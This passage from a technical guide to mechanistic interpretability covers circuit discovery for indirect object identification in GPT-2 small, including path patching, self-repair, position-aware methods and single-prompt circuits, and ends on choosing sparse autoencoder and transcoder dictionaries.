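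Tufanov and colleagues claim that the tool is 100 times faster than typical patching methods. The figure comes from Ferrando and Voita, who needed 5 seconds for indirect object identification. They compared this with the 8 minutes that ACDC's developers had reported for a batch of 50 prompts using their automated patching method. The ratio is 96, but ACDC is a slow baseline because it tests connections one at a time. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, timed a gradient-based alternative at 21 seconds, though in a different set-up.

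Unlike patching, the tool calculates shares of a sum and never changes anything in the model, so it can't show whether the model would still give the same answer without a given head. On the indirect object prompts, Ferrando and Voita's routes consisted largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had already found, plus several generic heads that appeared on almost every prompt. The generic heads dropped out when Ferrando and Voita compared the results with those for prompts containing three different names. *The Same But Different* (2024), which uses both methods to study multilingual models, notes that the routes require no minimal pairs but tend to include more generic components and give larger circuits.

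### Heads that cancel each other

A block can look unimportant because its heads have large but opposite effects. Suppose one head adds 1.5 to the logit difference and another in the same block subtracts 1.3, so the block's direct contribution is +0.2. A second block with two heads at +0.3 each contributes +0.6 and ranks above it, although its heads are far weaker. If no later unit responds to the change, ablating whole blocks gives the same wrong order, while ablating the first block's heads separately changes the logit difference by −1.5 and +1.3.

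This arrangement exists in GPT-2 small. In layer 10, head 10.0 raises the logit difference on indirect object prompts and head 10.7 lowers it. (The first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from 0.)

Adding up the absolute values of the heads' contributions solves the problem in the example, giving 2.8 for the first block and 0.6 for the second. This takes almost no extra time, since a single run provides the direct contributions of all heads. It is also worth using absolute values across prompts, because a head that adds 1 on half of them and subtracts 1 on the rest has an average contribution of zero.

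### Tracing the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues found their 26-head circuit by starting at the logits and working backwards. At each stage they asked which earlier heads directly affected the ones they had already identified. Ordinary patching can't answer this, because changing a head's output changes the input of every later unit. They therefore introduced path patching, which changes the output only for chosen receivers:

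1. Run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and on a version with three unrelated names, and store the activations from both runs.
2. Calculate what the receivers' input would be if one earlier head had its value from the second prompt. The change may pass through MLPs on its way, but not through other attention heads.
3. Give the receivers this altered input, run the rest of the model as usual and measure the logit difference.

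With the logits as the receiver, replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused large drops in the logit difference. These are the name mover heads, which attend mainly to the right name. To check that they copy what they attend to, Wang and colleagues multiplied the stream at a name by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Replacing heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference instead. These negative name movers also attend to names but lower their logits, possibly to make the model less confident when it might be wrong.

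Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary". They patched the paths into the name movers' queries, the vectors that help determine which tokens a head attends to, and found that heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 influence them. They named these four the S-inhibition heads, where S is the subject, the name that occurs twice. When they replaced the contributions of all four, the name movers attended more to "John".

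The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", but their output depends on where the first one was, so some other head must have moved that information there. Patching the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values (the vectors a head copies from) identified two kinds of head. Duplicate token heads attend directly from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend to the token just after the first "John", using information that previous token heads wrote there.

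Wang and colleagues tested whether these heads pass on a position or a name. Changing only the position information in the output of the duplicate token and induction heads reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but not its position caused less than 8% of that drop. In this task, induction heads therefore supply a pointer to an earlier token, whereas previous work had found them predicting the next token in a repeated sequence.

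| Class | Heads | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Mark the token after the first "John" as following it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition through the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
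| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are ablated |

The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but the circuit uses only 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the eight backup heads while checking for missing parts of the circuit. When they knocked out all three name movers, performance barely dropped, so they repeated the path patching on the damaged model and took the eight heads with the largest direct effect. In the intact model, four of these heads closely resemble name movers, two copy both names equally, one copies the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

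Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure how far a model makes up for the loss of a head by comparing two numbers:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In one study of Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of ordinary text, the model partly but not fully made up for the loss of many heads. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the right token's logit rose after the ablation.

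Not all of this involves another head taking over. A later unit may have been partly cancelling the first one. If a head adds 1.0 and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the reason for the subtraction, and the net loss is only 0.3. Another part comes from the final rescaling of the stream. Removing a head usually makes the stream vector shorter, and the model then divides by a smaller number, which raises all the remaining contributions. If r is the old scaling factor divided by the new one,

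change in logit = (r − 1) × old logit + r × change in direct effect

With r = 1.02, an old logit of 15 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. This is almost the same as in the first example, although no later head or neuron has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, but they consider the figure rough.

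Their advice for circuit searches is fairly reassuring, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large error in a head's estimated effect rarely changes which side of the cut-off it falls on. The exceptions are borderline heads and narrow sets of prompts on which other components fully compensate for the ablated head. Comparing direct effects with ablation effects identifies many of these cases, and ablating suspected substitutes together can confirm them.

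### What later work changed about the circuit

The published circuit is still a standard test case, but parts of the 2022 account need correcting, including the word "backup". Rushing and Nanda report that, on more general text, backup heads can also move names when nothing has been ablated. The backup heads also began to copy names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. It seems more likely that both groups respond to the same signal, which the name movers usually remove first, than that the model keeps a set of spares. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups arise from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the model. Rushing and Nanda propose instead that many layers each refine the current prediction, but they call this speculative and also give evidence against it.

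A more serious gap is that the circuit rarely reproduces the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the circuit chooses the wrong name when the model does. GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 prompts. Under mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but on only 15.2% of the errors. Its faithfulness was still 0.956, because errors are too rare to affect the average much. Some of the difference in agreement arises because close decisions are easier to change, but a difference remained when they compared correct and wrong answers that the model had given with similar confidence.

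They then searched for omitted heads that would reproduce the errors. Restoring 63 combinations of head and position raised agreement on the errors from 14.2% to 75.1% in a fresh test, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. When they instead biased the circuit towards the repeated name, agreement on the errors reached only 20.4%, so the added heads do more than make the circuit generally favour "John".

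Part of what the added heads supply is information about the object. Zhang and colleagues took the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced and replaced only what the added heads read from the object, for example by using the value for "snack" instead of "bone". This restored the right name in 107 cases, often by changing the output of the S-inhibition heads. The object being given should not affect who receives it, and it plays no role in the original explanation.

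Zhang and colleagues also corrected an assumption about keys, the vectors that a head compares with its query. Wang and colleagues had not investigated the name movers' keys at the right name, because they assumed that the name probably comes too early for its key to contain much about the task. Zhang and colleagues altered those keys by restoring the outputs of five first-layer heads at that position. The altered keys alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

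*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) maps the connections between units without using prompts. For each pair, it measures how closely the directions one unit writes to match those the other reads from. In GPT-2 small, one group of strongly connected heads contains two of the three name movers and all five induction heads that the study counts. Ablating a group destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated sequences. This supports the idea that name movers and induction heads are closely linked, but a match in the weights shows only that information could pass between them, not that it does on a given prompt.

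### Coarse first or everything at once

Working from blocks down to smaller units saves many patching runs. If an analyst keeps five of Gemma-2-2B's 26 blocks, 46,120 heads and neurons remain. Testing them at ten runs a second takes 77 minutes, compared with 6.7 hours for the whole model. The analyst risks missing units that matter in the other 21 blocks.

Automated methods avoid choosing blocks by hand, but most still treat whole heads and MLPs as units. Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC in 2023. It goes through the connections one by one, ablates each and measures how far the model's output probabilities move. If the extra change is below a threshold, the connection stays out of the circuit. Edge attribution patching replaces these tests with an estimate for each connection:

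estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient of the score

The method is fast because one set of gradients is enough to estimate the effect of every connection. However, a gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. Suppose the score is A + B but cannot exceed 1, and two heads supply A = 1 and B = 1. A small reduction in either has no effect, so both gradients are zero and the method discards both heads, although removing them together would destroy the behaviour. ACDC would remove the first head it tests and keep the other. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. If A and B rise together from 0 to 1, each gradient is 1 until they reach 0.5 and 0 after that, so EAP-IG credits each head with half of the score.

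Haider and colleagues go further and search several levels together. They attach an adjustable mask m to every attention block, head, MLP and neuron, and calculate the activation as

m × clean activation + (1 − m) × corrupted activation

Training adjusts all masks at once, closing as many as possible while preserving the model's output and the right answer. At the end, each mask is either open or closed, and closing a block also closes everything in it. The method was compared on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small with edge attribution and two other mask-based methods, Edge Pruning and DiscoGP. Edge Pruning trains a mask for each connection, and DiscoGP trains masks for both connections and individual weights.

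| Method | Time | GPU memory | Heads removed | MLP neurons removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution | 21 s | 73 GB | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Edge Pruning | 46 min | 33 GB | 43% | 0% | 95% |
| DiscoGP | 49 min | 18 GB | 59% | 0% | 93% |
| Multi-granular node pruning | 6 min | 6 GB | 76% | 74% | 96% |

The comparison favours node pruning somewhat. A head in the Edge Pruning circuit counts as removed only if it has lost its connections, and edge attribution used so much memory because Haider and colleagues loaded all the data as one batch. Edge attribution's accuracy of 0% is for a circuit with 97% of the connections removed. Zhang and colleagues kept 6,498 connections using EAP-IG and got a faithfulness of 0.987. Still, a search over whole MLPs leaves a lot unexamined, since about half the neurons were unnecessary even in the six MLPs that node pruning kept.

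A small circuit with high accuracy may not be the mechanism the model normally uses. The node-pruned circuit contains no attention in layer 8, where Wang and colleagues found two of the four S-inhibition heads, or in layer 11, where they found a negative name mover. Its average logit difference is 5.0, well above the 3.6 they measured for the full model on their own prompts. The training objective rewards a clear margin between the names, which favours removing heads that oppose the right answer. Node pruning also finds only the units, not the connections between them.

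*Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), which introduced DiscoGP, warns that connections left out of a circuit found by patching may still carry a good deal of information about the task to the output.

Gradients can now score every neuron in seconds or minutes, so saving computing time is no longer a strong reason to discard blocks early. The better reason to start with blocks and heads is that a person can check them individually with real ablations. An analyst can use the coarse results to decide what to examine first without discarding the remaining blocks. Before leaving a block out, it is worth checking whether its heads have effects with opposite signs, how much the block matters when likely substitutes are also ablated, and how it affects prompts the model gets wrong.

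## Finding the token positions that matter

Patching the residual stream at the last token, where the model produces its answer, was enough to compare blocks. But much of a circuit's computation happens earlier in the prompt, and the same head can do different things at different tokens.

### One head, many nodes

A transformer runs every attention head at every token position, using the same learned weights on a different input each time. At each position, the head computes a new query, which gives new attention weights and a new output for that position's residual stream. On a 15-token prompt, the 144 heads of GPT-2 small produce 2,160 separate outputs, and an analyst can replace any of them individually.

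Wang and colleagues treat each pair of a head and a position as a node. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a duplicate token head belongs to the circuit at the second "John". The same head's output at "store" is outside the circuit, so they replace it with its mean. Likewise, a sparse feature that is active at both "John" and "to" has two activations, and different later units may use each one.

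### A layer-by-position map

Patching the residual stream at every token position, instead of only the last, shows where the important information is at each layer. The effects form a grid with layers as rows and tokens as columns.

*Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens, makes such a map for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. It uses eight prompts of 15 tokens, so patching each position in each of the 12 layers takes 180 patches. The prompts come in pairs that differ only in the name in the second clause, and each prompt serves as the counterfactual for its partner. The average logit difference is 3.55 on the original prompts and −3.55 on the counterfactuals, so an effect of 1 means the logit difference rises by 7.10.

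For the running example, with "Mary gave a drink to" as the changed ending, the result looks roughly like this:

| Layers | "Mary" | First "John" | Second "John" | Final "to" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 0 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 | 0 | Falling | Rising |
| 9 to 11 | 0 | 0 | Near 0 | Near 1 |

Until layer 7, restoring the second "John" alone recovers almost the whole score. Heads in layers 7 and 8, the layers that contain the four S-inhibition heads, then carry the information to the final token. From layer 9 onwards, only that position matters.

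The first two columns are zero because the two prompts are identical up to the second "John". A token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so restoring "Mary" replaces a vector with an exact copy of itself. The model needs "Mary" to give the right answer, but this pair of prompts can't show that. Showing it requires a counterfactual that also changes the first two names, such as the version with three unrelated names.

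Combining the map with the heads' attention patterns gives the full route:

| From | To | Layers | What the heads carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "John" | "went" | Early | That the previous token was "John" |
| First "John" and "went" | Second "John" | 3, 5 and 6 | Where "John" appeared before |
| Second "John" | Final "to" | 7 and 8 | Which name to avoid |
| "Mary" | Final "to" | 9 and 10 | The name itself |

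The last of these moves is also missing from the map, because "Mary" has the same vector in both runs. Once the final token has the right information about the repeated name, the name movers can copy "Mary" without any other change.

An analyst can make the same kind of map for the outputs of attention layers or MLPs. In the TransformerLens example, early attention layers matter at the second "John", later ones matter at the final token, and attention has little effect elsewhere. Among the MLPs, only the first has much effect, and only at the second "John". The tutorial tentatively suggests that the first MLP acts as an extension of the token embedding, which would make it important wherever the two prompts contain different words.

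### Effects that cancel between positions

Many automated methods calculate an effect at each position and then add these effects into a single score for each head or connection. The invented figures below, for three heads on a 15-token prompt, show how this can go wrong.

| Head | Second "John" | Final "to" | Each other token | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
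| A | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| B | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| C | +0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Head A has the strongest effects but ranks last by the sum, and averaging gives the same order because it only divides each sum by 15. Head A's total of zero is a poor reason to leave it out of a circuit, though it may be a good estimate of the effect of patching the head at every position at once. Using absolute values fixes head A's ranking but still places head B above head C, even though head B has no sizeable effect at any position.

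*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The researchers ranked the connections between units with and without cancellation across positions, and 17.1% of the top 1% of connections differed between the two lists. Changing only the sample of prompts changed 3.9% of the top 1%. Ranking by the sum of absolute values instead of the largest absolute value changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for a change of sample.

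### Position-aware circuit discovery

Haklay and colleagues avoid these errors by scoring each connection separately at each position. Their method, PEAP, extends edge attribution patching, which multiplies the change in a unit's activation by a gradient. That formula works for two units at the same position but has no term for a head that reads from another token. PEAP therefore adds three kinds of connection for each head: to the query at the position where the head writes, and to the key and value at each position it can read from.

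To score one of these, PEAP replaces a single query, key or value with its counterfactual version, recalculates the head's output, and multiplies the change by the gradient of the score with respect to that output. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on "Mary", where the value is 2, and 0.1 on a token where the value is 0. (Real values are vectors, but single numbers are enough here.) The output is 1.8. Let the gradient be 0.5:

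- If the counterfactual value at "Mary" is 1, the output falls to 0.9 and the estimated effect is −0.9 × 0.5 = −0.45.
- If the counterfactual key at "Mary" lowers the weight there to 0.5, the output falls to 1.0 and the estimated effect is −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.40.

In both cases the head's calculation is exact, including the way more attention to one token leaves less for the others, and only the effect on the rest of the model is an estimate.

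A greedy search then builds the circuit from the highest-scoring connections. Haklay and colleagues first tried this on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 41. They measured a circuit's faithfulness by how often it predicted the same token as the full model. The position-aware circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones, with orders of magnitude fewer connections. Some of that reduction is automatic, because a circuit that ignores position has to include a connection at every token even if it matters at only one. The advantage also held for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and for a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B.

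All the prompts about years have the same number of tokens, so position 5 plays the same role in each of them. Ordinary prompts rarely line up this way. Haklay and colleagues handle them with a schema, a list of labelled spans that appear in the same order in every prompt. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another would both fall under "Subject". The method adds up the scores of all token-level connections between two spans, averages the totals over the prompts, and builds a circuit whose positions are spans. To test the circuit on a particular prompt, the method converts each connection between spans back to all the token-level connections it stands for.

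A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, can write the schema and apply it. It did better when Haklay and colleagues also marked the tokens they estimated, from gradients, to have a large influence on the answer. Claude put all four digits of the first year into one span without these marks, but separated the century from the last two digits when it had them, as a human-designed schema did. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human schemas. For indirect objects in Llama-3-8B, they were slightly more faithful, possibly because the human schema had been made for GPT-2 small.

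Schemas can't combine prompts whose spans come in different orders, so "Mary gave John a drink" and "John got a drink from Mary" would need separate analyses. The method also adds up scores within each span, so opposite effects can still cancel, especially in long spans.

### Reading an attention pattern

If a position-aware circuit contains a connection from "Mary" to the final "to", the natural next step is to look at the attention pattern of the head involved. This pattern is a grid of weights, with a row for each token position and a column for each position it can attend to. Each row sums to 1, and the weights on later tokens are zero. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads put an average weight of 0.51 on the second "John" in the row for the final "to".

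A high attention weight doesn't show that the head copied anything important, because the vector that the OV circuit produces from the source token may be tiny. If a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a comma whose vector has length 0.2, and 0.1 on "John", whose vector has length 6, the comma contributes a vector of length 0.18 and "John" contributes one of length 0.6. Even a long vector may point in a direction that no later unit uses, or be identical in the original and counterfactual runs.

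The LM Transparency Tool's contribution maps help identify the token positions that matter. Tufanov and colleagues explain that the values in a head's map sum to the head's importance at that step, so an unimportant head has an almost empty map even if its attention pattern is striking.

Patching can separate where a head attends from what it copies. The TransformerLens tutorial restores either the attention pattern or the value vectors of each head. For the S-inhibition heads, restoring the value vectors produces most of the effect, because the heads attend to the same position in both runs but the vector at that position differs. The name movers depend on their patterns instead, because the vectors for the two names are the same in both runs and only how much the heads attend to each name changes.

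### Circuits for single prompts

Everything so far has pooled many prompts, which can hide differences just as pooling positions can. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, a paper from February 2026, instead traced a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method, ACC++, needs one run of the model and no counterfactual prompt. It starts from the heads that contribute directly to the answer's logit and asks why each one attends from one token to another:

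1. Write the vectors at the two positions as sums of the outputs of earlier units.
2. Split the head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for the reading token and one for the source. Each earlier unit's output along one such direction is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each signal adds to the attention weight, allowing for competition from all the other tokens.
4. Remove the signals in order of importance until the weight drops below a threshold. The signals removed become connections in the circuit.

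The method then repeats this for the earlier heads it has found. Every connection explains why a head attends where it does, so the circuits contain less information about what the head copies, which is what matters most for the S-inhibition heads.

Franco and colleagues used 15 sentence templates, each with the right name either first or second, and wrote 100 examples of each combination, for a total of 3,000 prompts. For each model, they traced the prompts it answered correctly. They defined the distance between two circuits as 1 minus the fraction of all their distinct connections that appear in both. For example, two circuits with ten connections each, six of them shared, have 14 distinct connections and a distance of 1 − 6/14 ≈ 0.57.

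None of the three models had a single circuit for the task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two families according to which name came first. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped by wording, so "working at the" and "commuting to the" gave different circuits. Gemma-2-2B had no clean grouping, and its circuits for prompts from the same template were hardly more alike than its circuits across the whole dataset. Franco and colleagues suggest studying the circuit in each family with the smallest average distance to the others.

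A pooled circuit leaves out two kinds of difference found in GPT-2 small. Different heads can do the same job. Head 4.7 receives nearly the same signal when the right name comes first as head 3.2 does when it comes second. If each had an effect of 0.8 on half of the prompts and none on the rest, both would average 0.4, and a cut-off of 0.5 would remove them both, although one of them matters on every prompt. The same head can also work differently across prompts. Name mover 9.9 appears in both families, but the signals that direct its attention point in largely opposite directions. When the right name comes second, several heads mark it as the second item of a pair, and 9.9's attention depends on that mark. When the right name comes first, 9.9's attention depends on more general signals about parallel structure.

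A language model wrote those descriptions, and they deserve some caution. A second check tested whether a description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random text. 63% of the signals passed in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in Gemma-2-2B.

How different the circuits look also depends on the level of detail. The families were clearest when Franco and colleagues compared connections along with their directions, and less clear when they compared only heads and MLPs. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that circuits of heads and MLPs recur across prompts while circuits of neurons mostly don't. Wang and colleagues' pooled circuit also reproduces most of the average score. It seems fair to treat the pooled circuit as a list of the heads involved, and to use single-prompt circuits to find out how those heads work together.

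Tracing single prompts is also useful for questions that have no template. *Query Circuits* (2026) reports that, on average, 1.3% of a model's connections can recover about 60% of its performance on a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. But a circuit found on one question may not apply to others, so a claim about a whole task requires comparing circuits from several questions.

### The word at a position may not explain its role

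A position in a layer-by-position map can matter because of information that heads brought there from other tokens, so the map is not a list of important words. In the final column of the map above, restoring the vector at "to" recovers nearly the whole score from layer 9 onwards. Both prompts have the same word there, so the effect must come from other tokens.

The same is true of "went". Induction heads read it because it records that the previous token was "John", so the verb's meaning has no obvious role in the explanation. Even the second "John" mainly supplies a position rather than a name.

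The analyst can check whether a position matters because of its word by changing that word in both the original and the counterfactual prompt, for example from "went" to "walked", and repeating the patching. If the effect is unchanged, the word probably isn't the reason the position matters. To find out what the position holds, the analyst has to break down its vector.

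## Choosing a feature dictionary and reading one feature

Breaking a vector into features requires a feature dictionary, and researchers have published hundreds for popular open models. The choice of dictionary determines which features can appear in the circuit and how much of the model's activity is left in the error term.

### SAE or transcoder

An SAE reconstructs the activation it receives, so its features describe what the model represents at one point. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features also describe a step of the computation.

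This difference matters for circuits. With an SAE on each side of an MLP, an analyst can see which features go in and which come out, but every path between them runs through thousands of neurons whose response depends on the rest of the input. A transcoder takes those neurons out of the path. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, point out that the direct connections between two transcoder features become linear if the attention patterns stay fixed. If the rescaling factors stay fixed too, an earlier feature adds this much to a later feature's input:

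activation of the earlier feature × (its output direction · the later feature's input direction)

If the earlier feature has an activation of 3 and the dot product is 0.4, the feature adds 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The dot product comes from the weights alone, so it is the same on every prompt.

The drawback is that a transcoder can be accurate without computing its output the way the model does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that it may rely on shortcuts instead. Suppose an MLP writes a certain vector only when A and B are both present. If A almost never occurs without B in the training text, a transcoder feature that checks only for A will be nearly as accurate. The resulting circuit leaves out B and wrongly predicts that the MLP will write the vector when a prompt contains A without B.

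Evidence is mixed on whether transcoders or SAEs are more accurate. Lieberum and colleagues found that, at the same L0, transcoders raised the loss of Gemma 2 2B more than SAEs on the MLP output did. They suggest several possible causes, including Gemma's gated MLPs and errors in their own implementation. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports that transcoders matched or slightly beat SAEs in all six comparisons, but these measured reconstruction error in an image model, so they are weak evidence about the loss of a language model.

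One variant of the basic transcoder, the skip transcoder, adds a matrix from the MLP's input to its output. The matrix handles the linear part of the MLP, and the features cover the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that this lowers the reconstruction error at a given L0, but the analyst then has to trace some of the influence through a dense matrix as well as through features.

A cross-layer transcoder reads the input of one MLP and helps to predict the output of that MLP and all later ones. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that either cross-layer or per-layer transcoders can be used to find circuits. The cross-layer kind suits a concept that several blocks work on together, which per-layer transcoders would represent as a chain of similar features. On a test prompt, McDougall and colleagues needed fewer cross-layer features than per-layer ones to account for a given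 share of the influence on the answer. But they trained the cross-layer kind only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, and a full cross-layer transcoder for a 26-block model has 351 sets of output directions, compared with 26 for per-layer transcoders.

### Site, width and L0

A dictionary for the residual stream covers everything that earlier blocks have written. It is a good choice for finding out what a position holds, but less convenient for analysing a circuit. A feature that block 5 writes may persist until block 14 and appear in every dictionary in between, and none of them shows which part of the model wrote it.

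A dictionary for attention outputs or MLP outputs covers only what that part adds. A circuit usually needs both, so it makes sense to combine transcoders for the MLPs with SAEs for the attention outputs. McDougall and colleagues trained their attention SAEs on the heads' outputs before the model combines them, so each feature's direction splits into one segment per head. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on the heads' combined output.

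Width is the number of features in the dictionary. Wider dictionaries generally have smaller errors and include rarer concepts, but they take more memory and compute. An SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has about 75 million weights. One with 1,048,576 features has 4.8 billion, more than twice as many as the model has outside its embeddings. Wider dictionaries also tend to split one concept among several features, which makes a circuit larger and harder to interpret.

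L0 affects the size of a circuit even more directly. With one dictionary per block, a 20-token prompt in a 26-block model has about 5,200 active features at an L0 of 10 and 52,000 at an L0 of 100. The sparser dictionary leaves far fewer features to search, but more of the activation ends up in the error term.

Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* page generally recommends 64k or 256k features and an L0 between 30 and 60. This advice is hard to follow for a full circuit with SAEs or per-layer transcoders, because Gemma Scope 2 includes medium-L0 versions of these at only four layers of each model. The versions that cover every layer have 16k or 256k features and a target L0 of 10 or 100. The cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models cover every layer with a target L0 of 50 and have 256k or 512k features.

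### Activation rules

The activation rule decides which features count as active at a token.

| Rule | Active features | Effect on a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | All with a score above 0 | Simple to trace, but training with an L1 penalty shrinks the activations |
| JumpReLU | All with a score above their own threshold | Each feature depends only on its own score, but weak evidence disappears |
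| TopK | The k highest scores at each token | Limits the number of nodes, but features compete for places |
| BatchTopK | The highest scores across a batch, then a fixed threshold in use | The number of nodes varies between tokens |

Competition between features in TopK complicates tracing. If k is 2 and three features score 5, 3 and 2.9, the third is inactive. Ablating something that supports the second feature can make the third active, even though the third feature's own input has not changed. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a feature's activity changes only if its own input does, which is a reason to prefer them for circuits. The Qwen-3 transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* use ReLU and have 163,840 features each.

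Matryoshka training works alongside any of these rules. It trains small groups of features at the start of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, while also training the whole dictionary to reconstruct it. The early features therefore have to cover general concepts. Gemma Scope 2 uses a version of this method, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* cites evidence that it reduces absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate where a more specific one does.

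### The public suites

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) released 256 SAEs for one model, Llama-3.1-8B. Later suites cover whole families of models. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes SAEs for seven models of up to 35 billion parameters. Some of these are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights on each token.

| Suite | Models | Sites | Width | Rule and L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
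| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoders | 16k to 1M | JumpReLU, 10 to 150 |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Every layer and sublayer | 32k and 128k | Modified TopK |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream | 32k to 128k | TopK, 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | 16k and 65k for the 1.7B model | JumpReLU, 80 or 160 for the 1.7B model |

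Gemma Scope 2 is the best suited of these to circuit analysis because it has transcoders for every layer. Its million-feature dictionaries cover only the residual stream at four layers. Qwen-Scope is better suited to finding and steering features than to showing which part of a block produced them. The suite by He, Wang and colleagues covers only layers 0 to 8 of the 8B model, and in their June 2026 paper they promised the weights "in the coming months".

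A suite's listed L0 can also hide variation between layers. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares features with the model's own neurons, using 16k-feature transcoders from the original Gemma Scope. Their average L0 ranged from 70 in layer 7 to 115 in layer 0, so a count of active features per layer would partly reflect the choice of dictionary.

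### Reconstruction quality and the cost in loss

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance:

1 − average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation

A perfect dictionary has an explained variance of 1, and one that always outputs the mean has an explained variance of 0. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a JumpReLU SAE with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and got 0.85 at an L0 of 160. The remaining 0.15 is a ratio of squared lengths, so the error vector is typically √0.15 ≈ 0.39 times as long as the activation's distance from the mean.

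To find out how much the error affects the model's predictions, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the later layers and measure the increase in prediction loss. If the loss rises from 2.5 to 2.6, the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about 10%. Some papers instead compare this increase with the increase from replacing the activation with zeros. If zeros would raise the loss to 10, the same SAE recovers 1 − 0.1/7.5, or 98.7%, of the loss, which is high mainly because zeros raise the loss so much.

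The two kinds of measure can give different results. In Qwen3-1.7B, He, Wang and colleagues found that L0 had little effect on explained variance, but a larger L0 generally brought the model's performance closer to the original. They also found that SAEs for the residual stream and MLP outputs preserved performance well in the first two layers, much less well in layers 2 to 4, and gradually better after that.

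Reports differ on which site's SAEs perform worst. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues consistently found that residual stream SAEs increased the loss more than MLP or attention SAEs, though explained variance was similar. One likely reason is that later layers receive all their input through the residual stream, so they have no intact copy of whatever the SAE gets wrong. In Qwen3-1.7B, however, He, Wang and colleagues found that attention SAEs did worst. It is therefore safer to check the loss for the particular dictionary than to assume that one site is always better. These tests also insert only one dictionary at a time, and errors can accumulate in a circuit that has one in every block.

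### Reading a feature on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia hosts Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope, along with smaller releases for newer models such as Gemma 4. Each feature has a page showing the text examples that activate it most strongly, the tokens it promotes, and how often it is active. The page also has a box for testing other text.

A useful feature to start with is number 26371 in an SAE for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, one of the models on the site. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) measured it on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The table compares it with feature 8905 from the same dictionary.

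| | Feature 26371 | Feature 8905 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences where it is active | 5.2% | 74.2% |
| Average activation, all sentences | 0.161 | 0.195 |
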